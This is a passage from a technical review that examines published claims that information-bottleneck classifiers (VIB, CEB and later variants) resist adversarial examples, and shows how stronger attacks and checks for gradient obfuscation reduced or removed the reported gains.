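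The caption of the accuracy plot gives another reason for doubt, since it describes the untargeted attacks as easier to resist than the targeted ones. A well-functioning untargeted attack would succeed at least as often as a targeted one, because any image that reaches its target label is also misclassified. Unless the caption swaps the two attacks, the untargeted attack missed errors that the targeted one found.

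### VIB on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment was much smaller. Alemi and colleagues took the first 40 validation images and kept the 30 that their VIB classifier, with β = 0.01, labelled correctly. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to try to make the classifier label each image "soccer ball". For comparison, they also attacked the original Inception ResNet V2 and a deterministic baseline, neither of which had a bottleneck. The baseline had the same design as the VIB classifier and used the same precomputed features.

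| Network | Attacks that reached the target | Mean L2 change | Mean L∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic baseline | All | 6.45 | 0.18 |
| Original Inception ResNet V2 | All | 14.43 | 0.44 |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 17 of 30 | 43.27 | 0.92 |

The attack failed to produce its target label on 13 of the 30 images, and Alemi and colleagues described the classifier as resisting about 43% of the attacks. But the classifier mislabeled all 30 images, so its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%, as it did for the other two networks. They acknowledged this in a footnote and called the result a form of "partial" robustness, in which the attacker has more trouble choosing which wrong label the classifier gives but can still make it give one.

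The perturbations for the VIB network were larger and visible to a person in many of the images, while those for the other two networks were hardly noticeable. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so an L2 change of 43.27 is a typical change of 0.084 per value. The deterministic baseline's typical change was 0.012, smaller by a factor of 6.7 before rounding. The factor is only 3 relative to the original network, because the deterministic baseline was easier to fool than the original network, which supplied its features.

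Even the factor of 3 may overstate the gain for a defender who wants correct labels, because it compares the changes made by attacks aiming for one particular label out of 1,000. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could stop much earlier, and Alemi and colleagues didn't measure how early on ImageNet. The sample is also very small. The attack reached its target 17 times out of 30, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 37% to 75%.

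### CEB and VIB on Fashion-MNIST

Fischer's experiment on Fashion-MNIST is the most systematic comparison of compression strengths among the three papers. He trained four networks for each setting, 60 in all across ordinary, VIB and CEB models, and attacked them with targeted PGD in L2 and L∞ versions. The target was always "trouser", the most distinctive class. Fischer avoided the shirt classes because they resemble each other, so a switch between them might reflect the difficulty of telling shirts apart more than the network's robustness.

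For both CEB and VIB, robustness rose steadily as compression became stronger (lower ρ). CEB was more robust than VIB at every ρ, and more robust than the ordinary networks at every ρ except 5, the weakest compression. At ρ = 0, where the codes held just enough information to identify the class, the CEB classifiers combined high accuracy with strong robustness. Lowering ρ further to −1 added only a little robustness and sharply reduced accuracy.

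Fischer's networks differed only in their objective and in ρ, so the trend is good evidence that compression made this attack less successful. It is less certain how much compression improved accuracy under attack, because Fischer counted only the images whose label changed from correct to "trouser", then divided by the number that had been correct at the start. A dress that the network relabelled as a coat therefore counted as a failed attack. A collapsed classifier that labels everything a coat would get a perfect score, since it never predicts "trouser". A network can therefore score better by responding less to its input in general, which is an effect of very strong compression.

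Fischer also ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with the default settings of a software library. It succeeded on 100% of images against the ordinary network, 55.2% against VIB at ρ = 4, and 35.8% against both VIB and CEB at ρ = 0. This attack had no budget either, so the caution about the 2016 results applies here too.

He also used these attacked images to test whether an attack could be detected, even if the image wasn't classified correctly. A bottleneck classifier can compute its compression term for a single image, and an unusually high value suggests that the image is unlike the training data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, this check caught every attacked image for the CEB classifier at ρ = 0. For the ordinary network, Fischer had to use the uncertainty of its predictions instead, and 15.4% of the attacked images got past. But the attack wasn't designed to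 keep the compression term low. A white-box attacker would know about the detector and could add that term to the attack's loss. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such adaptation to be of very limited use.

### CEB on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, CEB seemed to beat adversarial training. Fischer trained three large networks at ρ = 0 and three at ρ = 5, and picked the one with the highest test accuracy from each group. He attacked both with seven steps of untargeted PGD, on all 10,000 test images and over a range of budgets. He compared them with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Fischer's network at ρ = 0 had a clean accuracy of 97.5%, and higher robust accuracy than Mądry's at every L2 budget and at every L∞ budget outside the range from 2/255 to 7/255.

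This exception is odd because the CEB network started ahead of the adversarially trained network, fell behind at small budgets and regained the lead at about 8/255. Beyond the small budgets, its accuracy was therefore falling more slowly. The difference could be real, since the other network was trained only against perturbations of up to 8/255. But a seven-step attack that made poor use of the larger budgets could produce the same pattern.

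Fischer and Alemi followed this up with a larger study, using the Wide ResNet 28×10, the design of Mądry and colleagues' network. The 17 CEB classifiers that trained successfully, all with ρ of at least 1, and an ordinary network of the same design had clean accuracies between 93.9% and 95.1%. The attack was PGD with 20 steps on all 10,000 test images, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. They also ran an L2 attack, choosing its strength so that it would be about equally hard for the adversarially trained network. (The paper calls the attacks untargeted in most places and targeted in one. The comparison with Mądry and colleagues' figures makes sense only if they were untargeted.)

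| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with batch normalisation | 97.3% | 0% | 73% |
| Ordinary, without batch normalisation | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
| CEB, without batch normalisation | 93.9% to 95.1% | Many above 45.8% | Over 80% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% |

Robust accuracy again tended to rise as ρ fell. In a separate test over a range of budgets, Fischer and Alemi found that the CEB classifiers they selected with ρ of 4 or less beat the adversarially trained network at most budgets. The classifier at ρ = 5 performed less well, and against some L2 attacks it did worse than the ordinary network. They suggested it may not have been compressed enough.

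The result depended on removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network using averages over many images. CEB classifiers of this design that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the L∞ attack, although a lower ρ still helped. Fischer and Alemi reported that batch normalisation made every small CIFAR-10 network they trained much less robust to L∞ attacks, but didn't explain why. Removing it might have made the networks more robust, or just made their gradients harder for the attack to follow.

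The L2 results should have raised suspicions about the attack. An undefended network kept 66% accuracy, while a network trained to withstand attacks kept only 45.7%. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise from L∞ to L2 perturbations. That may partly explain the gap, since a defence against one norm often gives limited protection against another. But it doesn't explain why the undefended network did so well. The simplest explanation is that PGD failed to find perturbations that the network misclassifies.

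The step size may have contributed to the reported robustness. Fischer and Alemi set each step to (4/3)(ε/n), where n is the number of steps. At a budget of 8/255 with 20 steps, each step changes a pixel by 0.53/255, and all 20 together can change it by at most 10.7/255. A pixel can therefore move from its original value to the edge of the budget, but not from one edge to the other, which is 16/255 away. Increasing n doesn't extend the total distance, because the steps shrink in proportion.

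### CEB on ImageNet

Fischer and Alemi also trained 86 networks on ImageNet, 80 of them with CEB, and attacked them with PGD aimed at a random wrong class. Both attacks took ten steps. The L∞ attack had a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 2/255. The L2 attack had a budget of 200 on a 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.78 on a 0 to 1 scale. They chose the L2 budget to make the two attacks about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. For each design, they reported the CEB classifier with the best clean accuracy, so they didn't select for robustness.

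The table gives their error rates as accuracies. In each cell, the ordinary network comes first and the CEB classifier second. AutoAugment automatically varies the training images, for example in brightness and contrast.

| Design | Clean accuracy | Under L∞ attack | Under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no AutoAugment | 76.0%, 77.2% | 0.5%, 9.0% | 0.3%, 19.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.5%, 78.1% | 0.6%, 2.7% | 0.3%, 10.3% |
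| ResNet-50, double width | 78.2%, 79.8% | 0.6%, 6.8% | 0.2%, 15.5% |
| ResNet-152, no AutoAugment | 77.6%, 78.4% | 0.6%, 16.2% | 0.6%, 29.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.3%, 80.1% | 0.6%, 16.2% | 0.8%, 30.9% |
| ResNet-152, double width | 79.3%, 80.7% | 0.7%, 20.7% | 0.9%, 32.0% |

CEB improved every figure, including clean accuracy, and the deeper networks gained the most under attack. Fischer and Alemi emphasised the relative gains, such as the 66-fold increase from 0.3% to 19.8%. As with the MNIST ratios, much of that factor comes from a baseline near zero. Even the best CEB classifier mislabelled 68% of the images under the L2 attack and 79% under the L∞ attack. These attacks were targeted, so untargeted ones might have lowered accuracy further.

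The paper's February 2020 preprint used an L∞ attack with the same budget and step size as the journal version, but with 20 steps instead of ten. Under the 20-step attack, the CEB version of ResNet-50 without AutoAugment had an accuracy below 1%, compared with 9.0% in the journal version. The two seem to be the same network, because the clean accuracy is 77.2% in both. Doubling the number of steps removed nearly all of the reported robustness, so the ten-step attack had not converged. The corresponding ResNet-152 had an accuracy of about 16% under both attacks. Its robustness may be more genuine, or its errors may be harder for PGD to find with either number of steps.

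### Fischer's transfer test

Misleading gradients can make a weak defence look strong, so Fischer tested for them with transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker perturbs images until they fool a substitute network, then shows them to the target, without using the target's gradients. Fischer used his CIFAR-10 network at ρ = 5 and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues as substitutes to attack his network at ρ = 0. The target was even more robust to these images than to direct PGD, and Fischer concluded that his networks were not masking their gradients.

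Carlini and colleagues recommend transfer attacks because these attacks are particularly good at getting around masked gradients. If the transferred images had fooled Fischer's network more often than direct PGD did, he would have known that PGD was missing errors.

The opposite result is much less informative, because transferred images are usually less effective than direct attacks against networks with useful gradients too. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept more than 64% accuracy under transfer attacks and about 46% under direct ones, and they considered this normal. Suppose 95 out of 100 images have an error within the budget, direct PGD finds 45 of these errors, and a transfer attack finds 25. The network passes Fischer's test, and its accuracy under PGD is 55%, but its true robust accuracy is at most 5%. The test only compares two attacks, and both can be much weaker than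 the best possible one.

The result also depends on the substitute. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing one as similar to the target as possible. Fischer's network at ρ = 5 was similar, but it was also a CEB network, so its gradients might have been misleading too. In that case, PGD would have produced adversarial examples that were weak against both the substitute and the target. The adversarially trained network probably didn't have this problem, since Athalye and colleagues found no sign that adversarial training obfuscates gradients. But it had learned very differently from the target, so the perturbations that fool it may not fool a CEB network. An ordinary network of the same design would have been a useful third substitute.

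Fischer compared only overall accuracies, but a transfer attack that is weaker on average could still fool the network on many images where direct PGD had failed. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks image by image. An image should then count as robust only if it survives every attack, which could have lowered Fischer's figures even with the same attacks.

Korshunova and colleagues later wrote that previous work had failed to investigate gradient obfuscation. This criticism is unfair to Fischer, whose paper they don't cite, but it applies to Fischer and Alemi's study, which reports no transfer test for the CIFAR-10 networks that appeared to beat adversarial training.

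## What stronger attacks left of those gains

Alemi co-wrote both the VIB paper of 2016 and the CEB robustness study of 2020. In 2021 he joined Korshunova, Stutz, Wiles and Gowal in testing such classifiers again with much stronger attacks. They presented the results at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They used only L∞ attacks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and didn't revisit the L2 or ImageNet results. They also trained new classifiers instead of attacking the original ones, so we can't use their figures to work out exactly how far off the earlier figures were.

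### VIB on MNIST

Korshunova and colleagues trained ten VIB classifiers for each value of β, using a different random seed for each classifier. Every network, including the ordinary ones they trained for comparison, had a clean accuracy between 98.2% and 98.9%.

The gains under FGSM reappeared, and VIB classifiers could be far more accurate than ordinary networks at budgets up to ε = 0.5. The best β was 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the 2016 paper. Pixel scale may partly explain the difference, since the 2016 attacks may have been only half as strong at the same ε.

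At ε = 0.5, VIB classifiers still scored above the 10% expected from guessing, so FGSM had clearly missed errors. Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD on the VIB classifiers trained with β = 0.01, using a budget of 0.2 and 40 steps of 0.01, just enough to move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other. When they increased the number of restarts, robust accuracy fell to zero.

Practically every test digit could be misclassified after a perturbation within the budget, but a single PGD run often failed to find one that worked. Korshunova and colleagues read this as a sign of gradient obfuscation. For a classifier in stochastic mode, some successes over many restarts could be due to chance, although averaging over 12 samples of the code makes this less likely. By comparison, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.3.

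Ordinary MNIST networks are also easy to fool at ε = 0.2, so a score of zero there doesn't show that VIB made the networks worse. The test at ε = 0.1 is more informative, because with enough restarts the VIB classifiers became less accurate than the ordinary network. At this budget, the bottleneck had made errors harder to find with one run of PGD but hadn't removed them.

### CEB on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the baseline was the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, which Fischer and Alemi had reported that many CEB classifiers exceeded. Korshunova and colleagues ran the same kind of attack, with steps of 0.007 and a single run per image. Twenty such steps add up to 35.7/255 per pixel, more than twice the budget's full width of 16/255, so this attack didn't have the short reach of Fischer and Alemi's.

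They included ordinary networks with the same layers as their CEB classifiers but no bottleneck or other regularisation. These networks overfitted and were not trained to be robust, yet some also scored above 45.8%.

A score above 45.8% under this attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Fischer and Alemi's comparison still has some value, because their own ordinary network, which had a different design, scored only 8% under their attack, far below many of their CEB classifiers. Something about CEB made PGD less successful there, but it may have made the gradients less useful to the attack rather than reduced the number of errors within the perturbation budget.

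Overconfidence is one plausible reason an undefended network would look so robust. Korshunova and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data, and without regularisation such long training tends to push the top logit far above the others. The cross-entropy gradient then shrinks towards zero, which leaves PGD with little signal for finding adversarial examples.

More restarts again considerably reduced the accuracy of CEB classifiers at ρ = 3. The final test used the sequence of Auto-PGD and MultiTargeted attacks described earlier. After its first stage, this sequence uses losses that don't flatten out as the classifier becomes more confident.

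| Network | PGD, 20 steps, one run | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Some above 45.8% | 0% |
| Best CEB classifier (ρ = 2) | Not stated | 15.8% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 45.8% | Not tested |

Every ordinary network fell to 0% accuracy. The accuracy of the CEB classifiers varied widely with the random seed, even at the same ρ, and the best kept 15.8%. All of them had a clean accuracy above 90%, since Korshunova and colleagues had excluded the runs that collapsed during training.

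The last two rows of the table aren't a fair comparison, because the combined attack would probably lower the adversarially trained network's score too. But that score would have to fall by 30 points to match the best CEB classifier's.

### Flat loss surfaces

Korshunova and colleagues also plotted the cross-entropy loss of their best CEB classifier as a surface around four test images (a truck, an airplane, a frog and a deer). Each plot starts at the original image and varies it in two directions, one towards the worst perturbation that PGD found and the other random.

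For adversarially trained networks, loss surfaces are typically smooth and sloping, so the gradient at the original image points towards higher loss. The CEB surfaces were instead flat over large areas, which explains why attacks that climb the cross-entropy loss made little progress. Korshunova and colleagues also call the surfaces "highly non-smooth". The two descriptions are compatible if the loss stays close to zero over most of the perturbation budget and then rises abruptly, since the gradient on the flat part would give an attacker no information about where the rise begins.

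Each plot shows only two of 3,072 directions, so a surface that is flat in both may slope in others. Korshunova and colleagues still suggested, based on the plots, that CEB classifiers could be robust to perturbations much smaller than 8/255. This suggestion fits the plotted surfaces, which are flat around the image, with the class boundary some distance away.

### What the re-evaluation left open

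There is solid evidence that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence for these networks. It is less clear whether they give any robustness beyond that of an undefended network, and Korshunova and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive on this question. The apparent gains disappeared on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 some CEB classifiers were significantly more robust than the ordinary networks even under the strongest attack, and nobody had explained why.

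They offered several possible reasons for the differences between seeds. Some networks may have started from unfavourable initial weights, and bottleneck classifiers are hard to train in any case. Part of the variation might also come from the attack, if unreliable gradients made it find one network's errors but miss another's, in which case 15.8% is too high. The sequence included no gradient-free attack, which could have shown whether this happened.

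The size of the gain is also uncertain because 15.8% is the best result from a group of networks whose scores varied widely. Someone who trains a single CEB classifier should expect a lower score.

It is also unclear whether compression was responsible. The ordinary networks had no regularisation, while the CEB classifiers had noise in the code, a pull towards class centres and a limit on information. Any of these could discourage extreme logits or keep the classes further apart. A fairer comparison would have included ordinary networks with another regulariser, such as dropout or weight decay. A later paper, discussed below, provides some evidence on dropout.

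Several of the original claims remain untested. Fischer's most robust CIFAR-10 network had ρ = 0, whereas Korshunova and colleagues already had runs collapse at ρ = 1. Their 18-layer encoder also differed in design from the wide network in the 2020 study. The deep ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy held up when the number of PGD steps doubled, would be the most interesting to attack again.

Korshunova and colleagues recommended that any claim of robustness for a bottleneck classifier include basic checks for gradient obfuscation, particularly if it compares a bottleneck with adversarial training. They pointed to a similar dispute about the β-VAE, the generative relative of VIB. Attacking such a model means finding an input that makes it reconstruct a visibly different image, such as an object of another class. Camuto and colleagues (2021) had found that a larger β made the model more robust,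 and Kuzina and colleagues (2021) challenged this using other measures of success. Korshunova and colleagues suggested that further work look for conditions in which CEB training reliably produces the more robust networks, study the stochastic mode more closely, and combine bottlenecks with adversarial training or with a penalty on the curvature of the loss.

### Four later variants

Papers on new bottleneck objectives kept appearing, often with a section on adversarial robustness. Four of these papers show how much robustness testing changed.

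Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, removed the noise and the Gaussian assumptions from the compression term. Instead, a second network T estimates the information from the formula

I(X;Z) = max over T of { E[T(x,z)] − log E[e^T(x′,z)] },

where x is the image that produced the code z and x′ is an unrelated image. T learns to give high scores to matching pairs and low scores to mismatched ones, and the encoder learns to make that difficult. Despite the name, the method doesn't train on adversarial examples.

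*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) adds a reward for uncertain predictions to the VIB loss. The derivation of VIB drops the label entropy H(Y) because it is constant. Weingarten and colleagues replaced it with the entropy of the classifier's output, capped at H(Y), and called the result VUB, for variational upper bound.

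*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* proposes LaT-IB, a method for training on data with wrong labels. LaT-IB uses one encoder for information about the correct labels and another for information about the mistakes, and penalises any overlap between the two codes. Its compression term is the same as in VIB.

*Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a penalty like CEB's to spiking networks, whose artificial neurons exchange discrete pulses over multiple time steps. The method, called SCIB, gives each class its own reference distribution with a learned mean and variance.

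None of the four papers reports restarts, AutoAttack or a check for obfuscation:

| Method | Attacks and budgets | Steps | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial bottleneck (Zhai and Zhang) | FGSM at 0.05 to 0.15, a targeted version at 0.1 to 0.3, DeepFool without a budget | One for the FGSM attacks | MNIST, FGSM at 0.1: 72.1% accuracy (VIB 16.4%) |
| VUB (Weingarten and colleagues) | FGSM at 0.1 and 0.5, Carlini–Wagner L2 without a budget | One for FGSM | ImageNet, FGSM at 0.1, β = 0.01: attack succeeds in 57.6% of cases (VIB 53.5%, ordinary 68.9%) |
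| LaT-IB (*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*) | FGSM at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | One | CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, FGSM at 0.05: 69.4% accuracy (VIB 52.3%) |
| SCIB (Zha and colleagues) | FGSM, PGD and BIM at 4/255 and 8/255 | Seven for PGD and BIM | CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255: 26.7% accuracy (ordinary 0.02%) |

### The problem with the single-step results

Three of the four papers measure accuracy within a budget only by single-step attacks, the kind that had produced the misleading gains on MNIST. Such attacks can miss adversarial examples that lie within the budget. In the ImageNet tests of Weingarten and colleagues, for example, FGSM succeeded against the ordinary network in 68.9% of cases at ε = 0.1 and in 67.7% at ε = 0.5. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a competent attack can't do worse with it. FGSM did worse because it always uses the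 whole budget, and its longer step overshot adversarial examples closer to the image.

The success rates are also hard to convert into robust accuracy because it is unclear whether they are shares of all images or only of those the network had labelled correctly. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 77.2%, so an attack success rate of 68.9% would leave it with a robust accuracy of about 8% in the first case and 24% in the second. The VIB and VUB classifiers had lower clean accuracy, at 72% to 76%, so the interpretation also affects how large their advantage looks.

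These classifiers decode a single random draw for each image. An attack that uses the gradient from one draw would be weaker against them than against the ordinary network, even if both were equally robust. Averaging over more draws, as in the 2016 paper, would remove this disadvantage.

LaT-IB's figures are also suspicious, but because they are too good. It scored 69.4% at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and still scored 49.6% at 0.2 (51/255). The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM at a smaller budget of 8/255. LaT-IB trains without attacked images. It might still have beaten adversarial training by this margin, but Korshunova and colleagues had seen undefended networks beat it too, under a stronger attack than FGSM, and those networks turned out to have no robustness.

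The comparison in the LaT-IB paper also has problems. Some of the rival methods clean up the labels with one network, then train a VIB classifier on those labels. For these methods, the attack also targeted the first network, and the VIB classifier trained on that network's corrupted output. LaT-IB was attacked only at test time. Its training also included FMix, which blends pairs of training images, so its lead over plain VIB may not come from the bottleneck.

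Zhai and Zhang's tables include the dropout comparison missing from the re-evaluation. On MNIST under FGSM at 0.1, an ordinary network scored 7.9%, VIB 16.4% and dropout 36.1%. On Fashion-MNIST at the same budget, the ordinary network scored 17.7%, VIB 17.1% and dropout 43.0%. On CIFAR-10, VIB scored 16.0% and dropout 14.5%. Regularisation with no explicit limit on information can therefore produce much of the gain, whether the gain reflects real robustness or misleading gradients.

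The paper's table contradicts its claim that its method is the best on every dataset and at every budget. Dropout did better on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 0.05, with 46.5% against 41.8%, and on Fashion-MNIST at 0.15, with 39.7% against 32.0%.

This method's information estimate is another reason to want a stronger test. VIB penalises an upper bound, so the true I(Z;X) can't exceed the value that training pushes down. Here, a network T with limited capacity tends to underestimate the maximum in the formula above, and Zhai and Zhang update it only briefly between changes to the encoder. The penalty can therefore fall because T no longer detects information that the code still carries. To save computation, they also estimate the information from only the subset of pixels to which the code is most sensitive. This makes the penalty more like a penalty on sensitivity, which could make the classifier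 more robust. But it could also flatten the gradients at the training images while leaving errors a short distance from them. PGD with restarts and a margin loss would help to distinguish real robustness from flattened gradients.

### Attacks that measure distance

Zhai and Zhang, like Weingarten and colleagues, supplemented FGSM with an iterative attack that has no limit on perturbation size. The iterative attack is more informative than FGSM because it measures how much an image had to be perturbed before its predicted label changed.

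Zhai and Zhang used DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest class boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On MNIST, the average L2 distance was 1.13 for the ordinary network, 1.36 for VIB, 1.86 for dropout and 2.20 for the adversarial bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.50, 1.11, 1.02 and 1.40 in the same order. DeepFool depends on gradients, so a poor gradient can lead it away from the shortest path and inflate the distance. The true distance to the nearest error may therefore be shorter than measured, and the size of the overestimate may differ between methods.

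Zhai and Zhang also compared values of β. Robustness to FGSM rose with β up to the point where further compression started to remove label information, then fell along with clean accuracy. They recommend choosing β at this point, which they identified by a bend in the curve of label information against input information. However, they plotted accuracy under attack against β only for FGSM, and the best β might be different under a stronger attack.

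Weingarten and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack to make the networks classify images as "soccer ball", as Alemi and colleagues had done. They tested 500 images, or 1% of the ImageNet validation set. At β = 0.01 the average distance was 788 for the ordinary network, 3,318 for VIB and 1,564 for VUB. VUB therefore lost more than two-thirds of the distance that VIB had gained, but its clean accuracy was two points higher. At β = 0.1 VUB had the larger distance, 3,575 compared with 3,318 for VIB. This last comparison needs caution because the table gives VIB the same distance and margin of error at both values of β, which looks like a copying mistake.

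These distances also seem too large. Two images of 299 by 299 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, can be at most 518 apart in L2, so the figures must use another pixel scale or be squared distances. If they are squared, VIB's advantage over the ordinary network shrinks from a factor of 4.2 to about 2.

Weingarten and colleagues also tested text classifiers on film reviews, using two attacks: Deep Word Bug, which misspells words, and PWWS, which swaps in synonyms. Obfuscated gradients matter less here because both attacks use only the classifier's outputs. In a sample of 200 reviews, PWWS fooled an ordinary language model on 100%, VIB on 41.6% and VUB on 28.4%, the last two at β = 0.001. This is some of the better evidence for a bottleneck in these papers, though the attacks are not white-box. It doesn't support the idea that more compression brings more robustness, since at β = 0.1 PWWS succeeded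 on 99.1% of reviews against VIB and on all of them against VUB.

In 2025, three of the four authors followed this work with *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, which derives a similar entropy term in a different way and gives it an adjustable weight. They added CEB classifiers to the comparison and tried more values of β. They again attacked the image classifiers with FGSM and Carlini–Wagner. The new objective matched or beat VIB and CEB under every attack in the paper except Carlini–Wagner, the stronger of the two image attacks.

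### A multi-step test on spiking networks

Zha and colleagues ran the only multi-step attack with a fixed budget among the four papers. PGD took seven steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, and BIM (basic iterative method) took the same steps from the original image. On CIFAR-10, with four time steps, the results were:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
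| Ordinary spiking network | 92.9% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| FEEL-SNN, an earlier defence | 88.1% | 16.2% | 21.3% | 1.7% |
| SCIB | 89.7% | 37.0% | 47.6% | 26.7% |

These results are more consistent with a working attack than those in the single-step papers. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, and a larger perturbation budget lowers it substantially. The ordinary network's accuracy falls almost to zero, so the attack works on at least one network of this type.

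It may still work less well on SCIB. A spiking neuron fires when its internal potential crosses a threshold, and the derivative of this all-or-nothing response is zero almost everywhere, so training and the attack both replace the derivative with a smooth function. The attack then follows an approximate gradient. Such attacks often need more iterations than usual, so seven steps are few. BIM did slightly better than PGD at 8/255, reducing SCIB to 26.0%, so PGD's single random starting point gave no advantage. The MNIST experiment of 2021 should have made it routine to test whether twenty starting points, with a hundred steps each, would help.

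Other results in the paper suggest that the robustness is fragile. With eight time steps instead of four, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 dropped to 16.1%. On CIFAR-100, with four time steps, accuracy fell from 64.7% on clean images to 6.3% under the same attack.

The experiment also doesn't show whether conditioning on the label helped against attacks, because the adversarial tests left out the standard bottleneck. Zha and colleagues compared SCIB with a standard bottleneck only under random noise, where the two performed similarly. Under the strongest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.5% without a bottleneck, 81.4% with the standard one and 81.8% with SCIB. Zha and colleagues say that the gains don't show SCIB to be better than adversarial training.

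### Testing elsewhere

Stronger tests were already normal for other defences when the last two of these papers appeared. In 2025, Yan and Yin called evaluation on AutoAttack an "unwritten rule". *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module to adversarially trained networks and does not involve bottlenecks. Its separate analysis of obfuscated gradients checks that the attack becomes stronger with more iterations, and uses AutoAttack to cover both white-box and black-box attacks. Both checks would be easy to run on any of the four bottleneck variants.

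Mutual-information penalties have rarely been tested under AutoAttack, but one such test comes from privacy research. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied defences against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a face-recognition network to reconstruct faces from its training data. One defence, MID, penalises the mutual information between the training images and the network's internal features. On a 152-layer network, it cut the share of recognisable reconstructions from 88.2% to 39.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 95.0%.

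Torp and colleagues found that such defences made networks easier to fool with adversarial examples. Across the defences meant to reduce information about the input, the reconstruction rate rose almost linearly with robust accuracy (R² = 0.95). Each percentage point of reduced leakage went with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on perturbation size. They attribute this to the defences shifting the network towards brittle features, which still predict the identity but contain little that a person would recognise as a face.

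This is the same failure as in the example with two features, but it isn't a clean test of compression. Torp and colleagues also used the kernel measure HSIC to estimate how strongly each layer depended on the input. For MID, HSIC hardly changed in three of the four layers they examined, and fell from 72.7 to 62.0 in the last. The penalty may have changed which features the network used without compressing them much overall.

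## Kernel penalties as a substitute for mutual information

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Torp and colleagues used to check how much MID had compressed, can also serve as a training penalty. In a network without noise, I(Z;X) is either infinite or fixed by the number of images, so it is not a useful training penalty. HSIC, which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, stays finite in such a network and has a gradient. It can be estimated from a single batch of training images, without a reference distribution or a second network.

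### How HSIC measures dependence

HSIC starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two items are. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the code Z depends on the input X, pairs of images that are similar as inputs should tend to have similar codes. With X′ and Z′ as a second, independent draw, HSIC measures this tendency as

HSIC(X,Z) = E[k(X,X′) k(Z,Z′)] + E[k(X,X′)] E[k(Z,Z′)] − 2 E[ E_X′[k(X,X′)] E_Z′[k(Z,Z′)] ].

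With Gaussian kernels it is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. For a batch of n images, the estimate is

(n−1)^(−2) tr(K_X H K_Z H),

where K_X and K_Z are n × n tables of similarities, tr is the sum of the diagonal, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ centres a table by removing its row and column averages.

Suppose a single number describes each of four images, with two cats at 0 and 1 and two dogs at 3 and 4. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance, K_X is:

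| | Cat at 0 | Cat at 1 | Dog at 3 | Dog at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at 0 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Cat at 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.011 |
| Dog at 3 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.607 |
| Dog at 4 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.607 | 1 |

Centring subtracts from each entry its row and column averages and adds back the overall average, 0.421. The entry for the images at 0 and 4 becomes 0.000 − 0.404 − 0.404 + 0.421, or −0.39. The eight within-class entries, including each image paired with itself, now sum to 3.055, and the eight between-class entries to −3.055.

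If the code is 0 for both cats and 3 for both dogs, its similarities are 1 within a class and 0.011 between classes. The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries, 3.055 × 1 − 3.055 × 0.011 ≈ 3.02, and dividing by (4−1)² = 9 gives an HSIC of 0.336. For the labels, the kernel is 1 within a class and 0 between classes. The same calculation for other codes gives the following values.

| Code | Values | I(Z;X) | HSIC(X,Z) | HSIC(Y,Z) |
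|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 2 bits | 0.295 | 0.339 |
| Class only | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1 bit | 0.336 | 0.440 |
| Copy divided by ten | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 2 bits | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Constant | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

HSIC is therefore not a direct substitute for mutual information. The code that keeps only the class has discarded half the information about the image, yet its HSIC with the input is higher than the exact copy's. Dividing the copy by ten discards no information but cuts its HSIC by 95%. A network without noise could therefore lower its HSIC penalty without discarding information, by shrinking its codes and scaling them up again in the next layer. In CEB, noise of a fixed size prevents this.

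### The HBaR loss

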